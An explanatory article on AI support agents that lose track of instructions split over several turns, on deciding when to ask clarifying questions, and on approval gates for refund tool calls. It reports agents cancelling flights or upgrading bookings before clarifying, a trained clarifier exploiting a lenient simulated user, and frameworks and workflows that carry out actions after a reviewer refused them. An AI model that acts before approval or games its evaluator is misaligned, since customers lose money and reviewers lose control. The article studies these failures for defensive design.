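Each of these tasks ends when the agent asks its question. In a real conversation, the user answers, often with only part of what the agent needs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them one at a time.

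Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and function calling. For example, "Refund €15 of A-101, because the lamp arrived scratched" would become "I'd like some money back", followed in later turns by the order number, the scratch and the amount. A language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to add.

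"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on instructions given in three forms: complete, split over several turns, and split but listed in a single message. The list was a control for whether splitting an instruction loses some of its meaning, which would lower scores on the list too. Models scored 95.1% as well on the list as on the complete instruction. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39%. On the function-calling tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 97.8% to 36.3%, while Cohere's Command A, which had the smallest drop, went from 98.5% to 72.0%.

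A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to do a task or that it does the task less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times. They used the 90th-percentile score to measure the model's best-case ability, and the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its unreliability. For example, if an agent succeeds in all ten runs with the complete request and in six with the split one, its best-case score stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On average, best-case ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the task but often failed to.

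This measure differs from pass^k and is rather unstable on pass-or-fail tasks, where just two failures in ten runs produce the maximum unreliability. Randomness in word choice explains only part of the unreliability. When the researchers minimized that randomness for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad runs, compared with 2.8 points for complete requests. Two turns were enough to cause the loss with GPT-4o and its smaller version.

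The scoring is lenient for an agent that makes write calls, because an assistant can give a wrong answer after the first message, get more information and still pass with a later answer. A support agent that guesses after "I'd like some money back" may have paid out €250 before it gets more information.

Later studies have found the same loss in other models and tasks. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, measured drops of at least 31% in five small open models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extended the result to questions that require combining several facts, with and without a search system, and found that the highest-scoring models weren't necessarily the most robust. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the original experiment on five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of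 2,989 comparisons, a model did clearly worse with the split instruction, either failing a task it had solved with the complete instruction or losing at least a tenth of the scoring range. The loss varied by model and task, and a high score on complete instructions didn't predict a small loss.

All of these experiments use simulated conversations. Laban and colleagues think the experiments underestimate the problem, because the simulated users always end up supplying everything the model needs. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users also never correct a wrong assumption, which biases the results in the other direction. A real customer who read "I'll refund €250 for A-102" would probably object, though the objection would help more if the agent announced the refund before making it.

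### Why early guesses persist

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to models that answer too soon. These models fill the gaps with assumptions, and when new details arrive, they revise their earlier answer instead of starting over. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages, so they lose details from the middle of the conversation. Long replies make this worse by adding more assumptions, which models can then confuse with what the user asked for.

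The agent loop makes this confusion possible because it sends the agent's earlier sentences, such as "refunding your €250 order", back to the model at every turn alongside the customer's own words. To test how much harm these old replies do, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average gain over 2,973 conversations was only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

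The effect is larger in some conversations than the average suggests. In a follow-up on 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates the benefit of the edits, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and a rerun can succeed by luck. Still, on Qwen3-14B, one of the models tested, the edits improved results more than unedited reruns did. Old guesses therefore seem to do serious damage in some conversations and very little in most.

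*Intent Mismatch* instead attributes the drop in performance mainly to the gap between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention explicit recovered much of the loss. This explanation is compatible with the first, since a model that misreads an opening message will also write a bad early answer and then build on it.

Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. Chen and colleagues argue that standard training encourages premature answers because it rewards the next reply rather than the outcome of the conversation. They first trained models to wait or ask when information was missing, but the models then waited too often. Next, they trained each model to give the same final answer when details arrived over several messages as it gave when they arrived together. The models regained 92–100% of their single-message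 performance on mathematics problems and, with a little extra training, recovered most of the loss on function calling. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability.

### Restating the request and starting again

An operator who can't retrain the model can change its input. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the user's information, on the programming, database, mathematics and function-calling tasks. One restated everything in an extra message at the end, and the other repeated all earlier details with each new message.

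| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating all the details in a final message recovered about half of GPT-4o's lost performance, while repeating them at every turn recovered less than a fifth. Laban and colleagues consider the final restatement unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. The operator of a tool-calling agent could partly get around this because the software can recognise a proposed refund. The software could hold the call, send the model a summary of everything the customer has said, and have the model write the call again. None of these experiments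 tested this.

Starting a new conversation seems to work even better. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one new message, and 76.6 when it received them at the end of an old conversation. The information was the same, so the earlier exchange must account for most of the difference. Laban and colleagues advise users who are getting nowhere to ask the model to summarize what they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. Reading the summary first lets the user catch any guesses the model may have included as things the user said.

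Neither method reverses a call that has already run. Suppose the agent refunds €250 for A-102 and the customer then explains that they meant the parcel that came yesterday. The agent may then correctly refund €40 for A-101, but the shop will have paid out €290 in total. A new conversation can make this worse, because the agent starts with no record of the first refund unless `find_orders` returns it or the software passes on a list of completed calls.

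Liu and colleagues observed this kind of damage in a simulated travel task. The user wanted to cancel a flight and book another but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the original flight before pointing out the contradiction.

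## Deciding when to ask a clarifying question

When a request could refer to either of two orders, the agent should ask which one is meant if the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose a user requests a refund for "my last order", and the agent estimates a 70% chance that this means A-102. Sorting out a wrong refund takes 20 minutes of somebody's time, and the question "A-101 or A-102?" takes one. If the agent refunds A-102 without asking, it will be wrong 30% of the time, so guessing will waste 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. That is longer than the one minute it takes to ask, so the agent should ask.

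The break-even point is a 1/20 chance of error, so the agent should ask if it is less than 95% sure and otherwise go ahead. If a wrong refund took only two minutes to fix, the break-even point would rise to 50%. The likelier of two options is wrong at most half the time, so the agent would then have no reason to ask.

Some mistakes may also lose more time than others. Suppose that wrongly refunding €250 for A-102 loses 20 minutes, but wrongly refunding €40 for A-101 loses 5. Guessing A-102 still loses 6 minutes on average, while guessing A-101 loses 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. A-101 is then the best guess, although it is the less likely order, and asking the question saves an average of 3.5 minutes before subtracting the time it takes to ask and answer.

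The rule so far assumes that the answer is correct, but customers can misread an order number. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a version for unreliable answers, in which the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the answer's error rate plus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from a mistake. If customers name the wrong order 10% of the time, the threshold in the first example rises from 5% to 15%. Asking now loses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 minutes, which is still less than the 6 lost by not asking. This version assumes that customers are equally likely to be wrong whichever order they mean, and that the agent follows their answer.

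The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

### Informative questions that don't help

Many methods for choosing questions measure uncertainty instead of cost. The usual measure is entropy in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely orders, about 0.88 bits if their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0 if one order is certain.

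A question's expected information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Asking "A-101 or A-102?" gains the full 0.88 bits if the customer answers correctly.

A question is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, even if the answer provides information. Suppose the agent asks, "Did you change your mind about the purchase?" It expects a "yes" with probability 37.5%. A "yes" would raise the probability of A-102 to 95%, and a "no" would lower it to 55%. The answer provides about 0.15 bits of information on average, but the agent would refund A-102 either way. Its expected loss is still 6 minutes, and the customer has taken a minute to answer.

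Information gain also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Asking "Was it the colour or the size?" could gain a full bit about the customer's reasons, which is more than asking about the order numbers would gain, but the answer would not affect the refund. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and add that information gain does not account for the stakes. The question about the order numbers would gain 0.88 bits whether the orders cost €4 or €4,000.

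Ask2Decide, a benchmark introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), scores questions by their effect on the decision. It presents each decision as an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice. A good agent asks only about the few facts that matter.

### Calculating a question's value during the conversation

Software can apply the rule directly if a model supplies the probabilities. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model list what the user might want and assign each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, the model then predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. The software calculates how much better the agent's best action would be, on average, after an answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with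 the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

One test was a guessing game in which the agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease, and lost points for every question it asked. Telling the model to ask questions when necessary gave inconsistent results. A confidence threshold could work well, but the best threshold changed with the penalty per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points, the calculated rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0, so the calculation must have overestimated the value of some questions.

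Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, also accounts for the possibility that the user may correct the agent after it acts. A proposed refund is much easier to correct than a completed one. If the agent writes "I'll refund €250 for A-102" and waits for an objection, a wrong guess takes perhaps one minute to correct. That averages 0.3 minutes, less than asking every time would take.

In a question-answering test with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. Even with the corrections added, the total was lower than the number of questions it asked when users couldn't correct it. For every other method, the total rose. On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In question answering with GPT-5.4-mini,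 a variant that used information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR, but it and another uncertainty-based method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

### Training a model on information gain

Both of these methods need extra model calls at every turn because the model has to simulate possible users, questions and answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work into training. It adds a small second model, the clarifier, to the agent. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's result, then writes either one question for the user or none.

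They trained it on retail conversations from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, as follows.

1. Take one point in a recorded conversation, together with a full statement of what the customer wants. The agent and the clarifier don't see this statement.
2. Have the clarifier write several candidate questions.
3. Have a simulated customer, who knows the goal, answer each one.
4. Measure how probable the model finds the true goal, first from the conversation alone and then with the question and answer added. The reward is R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)], where L is the length of the goal in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Asking nothing earns 0.
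5. Use reinforcement learning to make questions more likely if they earned more than the average of their group.

Calculating the true expected information gain would require averaging over everything the customer might want and might answer, which is too much to compute. The reward instead uses only the customer's true goal and one answer. After training, nobody knows the goal in advance, so the clarifier can't calculate the reward and relies on what it learned.

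In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey ones and settle the difference with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey sneakers earns a reward of −0.05, because the answer repeats what the conversation already contains. Asking for the payment method earns 0.65, because the answer reveals the gift card number, which makes each token of the true goal about 1.9 times as probable on average. However, a shop may require confirmation before any payment, and this reward would train the clarifier not to ask for it.

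The next table gives results for an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The clarifiers in the middle rows all use the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a model judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
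| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

Training on information gain cut the number of questions by more than two-thirds and carried over to airline tasks, which the clarifier had never seen. The clarifier trained on a judge's ratings did just as well on retail tasks but much worse on airline tasks. Deng and colleagues suggest that such ratings reward style rather than whether a question obtains useful information.

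The gains are small in absolute terms. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so the average improvement amounts to two or three tasks in each set. The last row of the table shows that Qwen3-8B failed at least 80% of the tasks even with all the necessary information, so missing information was only a small part of its problem.

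A more serious problem for an agent with write calls is that the clarifier runs after the tool call. In one run, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade with a $600 limit but didn't say whether the limit covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent upgraded the booking before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. A shop using this method would need to run the clarifier on a proposed refund before the software executes it.

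### Separating a vague request from a difficult action

An agent may report low confidence because the search is hard or because the request is vague. The search is hard if a customer clearly asks for a refund on "the blue lamp, order A-101" but the database contains forty similar lamps. A customer who writes "refund my last order" has made a vague request, even though the refund call itself is easy to make. Asking the customer a question helps only in the second case, and the agent can't distinguish the two cases from a single confidence score.

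Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty measures how much the user has left open, and action confidence measures how likely the chosen action is to help, given the agent's current understanding of the task. The method gets both by prompting alone, so it works with models available only through an API.

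The model reasons first, then rates how unclear the request is, explains the rating, chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. In the prompt's scale for requests, 0 means there is exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model must ask for clarification if it rates the request 0.5 or higher. Both ratings and their explanations stay in the conversation for later steps.

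Matsnev tested this with five models on online shopping (WebShop) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld), after removing details from half the tasks, so that "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The comparison prompt told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous or missing key details, and asked for a single confidence score. The first two rows below average Matsnev's results over the five models. The last row is a calculation for an agent that asks about everything.

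| Method | Shopping, F1 | Shopping, right decisions | Chores, F1 | Chores, right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to ask | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate rating clearly beats the plain instruction. With the plain instruction, four of the five models asked most of their shopping questions about requests that were already complete. But even the separate rating was right about whether to ask on only 49% of shopping tasks, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the vague shopping requests. On the chores, the separate rating did much better than chance.

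The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using two numbers. The new prompt defines the scale and tells the model to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. Adding the same text to the plain instruction might have produced some of the improvement.

The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its task. Average success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be chance, but some drops were much larger. On a set of simulated websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear and then barely considered what to do.

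### Overconfident models

The 5% rule works only if the agent estimates its chance of error accurately. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right 70% of the time. Suppose the support agent reports 96% confidence in A-102 but is right only 70% of the time in such cases. It will calculate a 4% chance of error and issue the refund, even though guessing wastes an average of 6 minutes.

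Matsnev found this kind of overconfidence in every method and benchmark tested. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where a wrong answer would matter more. They still got good results, so the estimates don't have to be perfect to be useful.

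Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more room to reason, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work on its answer instead of considering what information it still needed.

An operator can use saved cases to correct for an agent's overconfidence. If the agent reported at least 95% confidence on 200 refunds and got 30 of them wrong, the software should treat that level of confidence as a 15% chance of error and have the agent ask. Matsnev's request rating can't replace this error rate, because a rating of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of refunding the wrong order, and the threshold stays at 0.5 whether a mistake wastes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The best threshold also varied by model. On the household chores, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved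 DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

### Simulated users

The experiments so far all used simulated users, who tend to be unusually good at answering questions. In Matsnev's tests, the agent received the full request as soon as it asked about a vague task. Deng and colleagues found that a model can exploit this. With τ-bench's ordinary simulated customer, their clarifier learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information, which led the customer to reveal the next part of the goal. They had to train it with a stricter customer who answered only specific questions, but they still tested it with the ordinary one.

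In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person would write "I need help with a return under Sarah". Only 1% of the messages from a simulated user based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

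This difference probably distorts estimates of a question's value in both directions. If simulated users volunteer details, the agent has less need to ask, so the tests may understate how much questions help. But the tests may overstate how much each question achieves if the simulated users also answer every question fully.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a user study in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that an agent's success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. That is more than twice the average gain from Deng and colleagues' clarifier. Testing every method with the same simulator removes some of this error, but the ranking might still differ with real customers. The simulated users were also worse proxies for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular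 English.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some behaviors became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, checking whether it leaks information, invents facts or stops early. These checks catch broken tests, but a simulator can follow all its rules and still not behave like a person.

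Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and judge the outcome. In their study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### The cost of too many questions

Even a one-minute question takes up a lot of time if the agent asks everyone. Suppose a shop handles 5,000 refund requests a month, and 300 of them could refer to either of two orders, with the 70–30 odds from the first example. Guessing on all 300 would use 1,800 minutes. Asking about those 300 would use 300 minutes, but asking all 5,000 customers would use 5,000 minutes, far more than never asking.

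Too many questions can also make the agent worse at its task. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions their clarifier could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They think unnecessary exchanges fill the conversation with text that distracts the agent. Questions are also more disruptive when the user has turned to other work, because they have to stop and remember the task.

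Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models and its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. These counts don't measure whether the questions were worth asking.

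### How people treat the answer afterwards

In a November 2026 experiment with 180 people, clarifying questions had a side effect that simulated users would not have revealed. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each participant three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before replying, and replied to the other half immediately. For each participant, two of the three replies broke one stated requirement. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the instructions required installation within one.

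People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the reply (55 seconds on average, compared with 81). They accepted a larger share of correct replies unchanged (76%, compared with 61% in the other group), but also a larger share of faulty ones (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted faulty replies more often when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

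Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because one group got replies that matched their stated preferences and the other got replies that matched random ones. Zheng and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in how often people named the error. The participants weren't spending their own money, so real customers may check more carefully. But within one group, where the replies were equally personalised, people still gave less attention to errors close to what the assistant had asked about.

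The support agent could have the same problem. If it asks "A-101 or A-102?" and then proposes a €400 refund for A-101 instead of €40, the customer may check the amount less carefully because the agent has just got the order right. The customer's answer settles which order to refund, but the shop shouldn't treat it as approval of the whole tool call.

The experiment also weakens the case for proposing a refund and waiting for an objection. The average time lost with that option was only 0.3 minutes on the assumption that customers would notice every mistake. If they missed 39% of wrong proposals, the rate at which participants who had answered no questions missed faulty replies, the average would be about 2.5 minutes. A wrong order number may be easier to spot than a missed deadline, but asking first would lose less time on average if customers missed more than about 12% of wrong proposals.

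## How a tool call is paused, approved and resumed

After the customer answers "A-102", the model outputs `issue_refund(A-102, 250)`, and the call reaches the approval gate. Suppose the shop's permission policy, its rules about which calls need approval, requires every refund to wait for an employee's approval.

### One refund through the gate

In this pseudocode, a failed `require` line stops the refund.

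```
on_tool_call(call, conversation):
    r.key    = new_random_id()
    r.call   = call
    r.order  = read_order(call.order_id)
    r.status = "pending"
    save(r, conversation)
    show(r)                        # nothing more runs until someone decides

on_decision(r, person, decision):
    require r.status == "pending"
    require may_decide(person, r.call)
    if decision is "refuse":
        r.status = "refused"
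        send_to_model("Not refunded. Reason: " + decision.reason)
    else:
        r.approval = {person, digest(r.call), expires: now + 15 minutes}
        r.status   = "approved"
        execute(r)

execute(r):
    require now < r.approval.expires
    require digest(r.call) == r.approval.digest
    require read_order(r.call.order_id) == r.order
    r.status = "sent"
    result   = payment_system.refund(r.call, key = r.key)
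    r.status = "done"
    send_to_model(result)
```

The software intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system. It gives the request a random key, here rq-71, and reads the order, which shows €250 paid and nothing refunded. It saves the request and the conversation, so the program can shut down while it waits and a different server can continue the next day.

The employee reviews the request and approves it. The software checks that the employee is allowed to approve a €250 refund, then records a digest of the call, a short code computed from its exact text. A different order number or amount would give a different digest. The software has to write the call in a fixed format before computing the digest, because otherwise 250 and 250.0 would produce two digests for the same refund.

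Before issuing the refund, the software checks that the approval hasn't expired, that the call still matches the digest, and that the order hasn't changed. It then saves the new status, issues the refund, and returns the refund number to the model under the original `call_id`. The model can then write to the customer. If a check fails, the software doesn't issue the refund, and either returns the reason to the model or requests a new decision from the employee.

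### Approving, editing and refusing

Not all agent frameworks let a reviewer approve, edit and refuse a tool call. The table compares LangChain's toolkit, LangGraph, with those of Letta and Mistral, using Letta's *Human-in-the-Loop* and Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*. In all three, once a call is approved, the tool runs and the model receives the result.

| | LangGraph | Letta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
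| How the operator turns on approval | Adds a pause to the tool's code, or wraps the tool | Sets a flag on the tool, or on one agent's use of it | Lists the tool's name in the configuration |
| What the reviewer can do | Accept, edit the arguments, or respond with text | Approve or deny | Allow or deny |
| What the model receives after a refusal | The reviewer's text, as the tool's result | An error containing the reviewer's reason | No result from the tool |
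| What happens during the wait | A database holds the saved state | The agent accepts no other messages | The application keeps the conversation's ID, or stores the held calls itself |

Suppose the shop also shows the refund to the customer, who refuses it because they meant yesterday's parcel. With Letta, the model would receive an error with the customer's reason and could then propose `issue_refund(A-101, 40)`, a new call that needs its own approval. Letta recommends giving specific reasons. In its example, a reviewer refuses a command that would delete all test data and explains that only records older than 30 days should be deleted. The agent then writes a narrower command, which again pauses for approval.

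Mistral's basic web interface shows a refusal without a reason, although its Python library lets the application attach a message. Without a reason, the model may propose the same refund again. LangGraph's text response replaces the tool's output with the reviewer's words. If the text is only "the parcel from yesterday", the model may continue as if the refund had run. The operator can prevent this by starting every such response with "Not refunded".

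If the reviewer edits the call to €40 on A-101, the refund runs immediately, without another round with the model. In LangChain's example code, however, the model receives only the tool's result, and its original call for €250 on A-102 stays in the conversation. If the payment system returns only "Refund complete", the agent could well email the customer about a €250 refund. The result should therefore state what ran, for example "A reviewer changed this call. Refunded €40 on A-101."

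In Letta, a tool's approval flag applies only to agents that receive the tool after the flag is set. If the shop turns on approval for `issue_refund`, its existing support agent will keep paying refunds without review until someone changes that agent's own setting.

### Approval of exact arguments

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the rule that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. For example, an employee who approves "refund this customer" hasn't approved any particular amount. Agents have in practice executed actions that differed from the ones people approved.

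Once a call is approved, the gate should run the call it stored. Adding "approved" to the conversation and letting the model make the call again would produce new arguments that nobody has reviewed.

Comparing digests is useful when the request passes through a queue, a browser or another company's server, where its text could change. It may seem redundant when one program both stores and runs the call. The digest also has to cover anything the arguments refer to. If the shop approves a batch of refunds by file name, someone can still change the amounts in the file, so the approval should include a digest of the file's contents. In the UT Austin example, the approver accepts a digest of the quiz questions along with the quiz's number and the students who will take it.

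### Decisions that have no effect

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether approved actions ran and whether refused actions did not run.

The researchers first tested models in 100 situations where a customer decides on a proposed action. They wrote the situations using the retail tools from τ-bench and ran each one twice from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The models received the decision in the conversation and had to write the tool calls themselves. The researchers then checked the data for the result instead of having another model judge it.

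| Model | Approved actions completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one of two approved items and asked again about the other. In another, it stopped to tell the customer about a price difference, which may have been right. A larger set of 3,300 approved runs contained 68 failures. When the prompt restated exactly what the customer had approved, GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 runs in a subset, up from 142. However, only three tasks improved, which is too few to rule out chance.

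A framework can fail to act on an approval even if the model makes the correct tool call. CrewAI recorded every approval but failed to restart the approved step in 336 of 672 runs. The failures occurred when a workflow paused at a router or at a point where parallel branches join. All 672 refused steps stayed blocked, and after a repair to CrewAI's bookkeeping, all 672 approved steps restarted. The runs repeated 42 source tasks in arrangements chosen to expose such faults, so they don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use. In smaller tests, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK acted on every approval.

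Four of the 59 public n8n workflows that the researchers could compare had the opposite fault and carried out the protected action after the reviewer refused it. Three of them never checked the reviewer's answer, and one of those three published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would have passed a check that each workflow contained an approval step.

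A shop can look for these faults in the same way, by running each gated call twice on copies of the same data, approving one and refusing the other, and checking what changed in the database.

### Preventing a double refund

Suppose the payment system pays the €250, but the shop's server crashes before the reply arrives. After a restart, rq-71 still has the status "sent", and the software has no record of whether the money went out. If it doesn't retry, the customer may never be paid. If it sends the refund again as a new request, the shop may pay twice. The key solves this problem if the payment system supports it.

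1. The software sends the refund with key rq-71. The payment system pays €250 and stores the refund number under that key.
2. The server crashes, and the reply is lost.
3. After the restart, the software sends the same refund with key rq-71.
4. The payment system finds the key, returns the stored refund number, and pays nothing.

The software has to create and save the key before the first attempt, because the payment system would treat a retry with a new key as a second refund. The key can't be computed from the arguments alone, because two genuine €15 refunds on one order, for two scratched lamps, would then count as one. A payment system may block refunds totalling more than the order's price, which would stop a second €250 refund on A-102 but not a second €15 refund.

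The restarted software shouldn't repeat the check on the order, because the check would fail if the order already shows the first refund. After a long outage, it should check the status of rq-71 in the payment system before resending, because if the first attempt never arrived, resending would issue the refund on an old approval.

A pause can also cause a side effect to repeat, even without a crash. Until July 2026, an MCP server could ask the user a question while the original call stayed open. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) points out that the server's function now starts again from the beginning when the host resends the call with the answer. If `issue_refund` emails "We are processing your refund" and then asks for confirmation, the customer gets the email twice. LangChain's hotel-booking example pauses at the beginning of the function, so there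 is nothing to repeat.

The same can happen to tools that ran just before the pause. Mistral's Python library keeps their results separately, and Mistral tells developers to put them back first when the run resumes. Without them, the model has no record that those calls ran and may make them again.

MCP's request numbers can't replace the shop's key, because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires a new number for every retry, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the same after a broken connection. According to guidance from the US National Security Agency, quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The shop and the payment company have to ensure it themselves, for example by making the key an argument of `issue_refund`.

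### Requests that overlap, expire or go out of date

If the model returns `issue_refund` and `send_email` together, the software may have two requests pending. Letta and Mistral match each decision to its call by an ID, and Mistral accepts several decisions in one message. Approvals can be lost when they are sent in one reply. Deng, Lu and colleagues approved two order cancellations in a single reply in Google's Agent Development Kit, and only one of them ran. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but never when they sent the two approvals separately. Software can catch the loss by comparing the number of approved calls with the number that ran. It also needs a record of which calls depend on each other, so that refusing the refund cancels the email that confirms it.

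An approval should expire, and it matters when the time limit starts. In the UT Austin slides, an approval expires 15 minutes after a person grants it. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent requests permission to run a destructive database change, and the permission expires five minutes after the server sends the request. Those five minutes include the time the person takes to decide, so a shop employee who went to lunch would have to start again. The first design fits better for refunds that may wait overnight, because the request can stay open while each approval still expires soon after it is granted. The refund shouldn't run if nobody answers.

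The longer a request waits, the more likely it is that the underlying data has changed. While rq-71 is pending, a colleague might refund €100 of A-102 by phone. The employee then approves €250 based on data that shows no earlier refund, and only the check before payment reveals that €250 is now too much. The check should compare only the relevant fields, because otherwise a delivery update would cancel a valid approval. Ideally the payment system checks the balance and pays in one operation, since a check made even a second earlier can be out of date.

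The audit found this fault in Agno, another agent framework, which the researchers connected to a simulated bank. They approved a transfer on the condition that the account kept a minimum reserve, and then another payment reduced the balance. The transfer went through anyway in all four approved runs with each model. In a related test, the user withdrew an approved transfer and asked for a different one. Again in all four runs, the old transfer ran before the agent had processed the new message.

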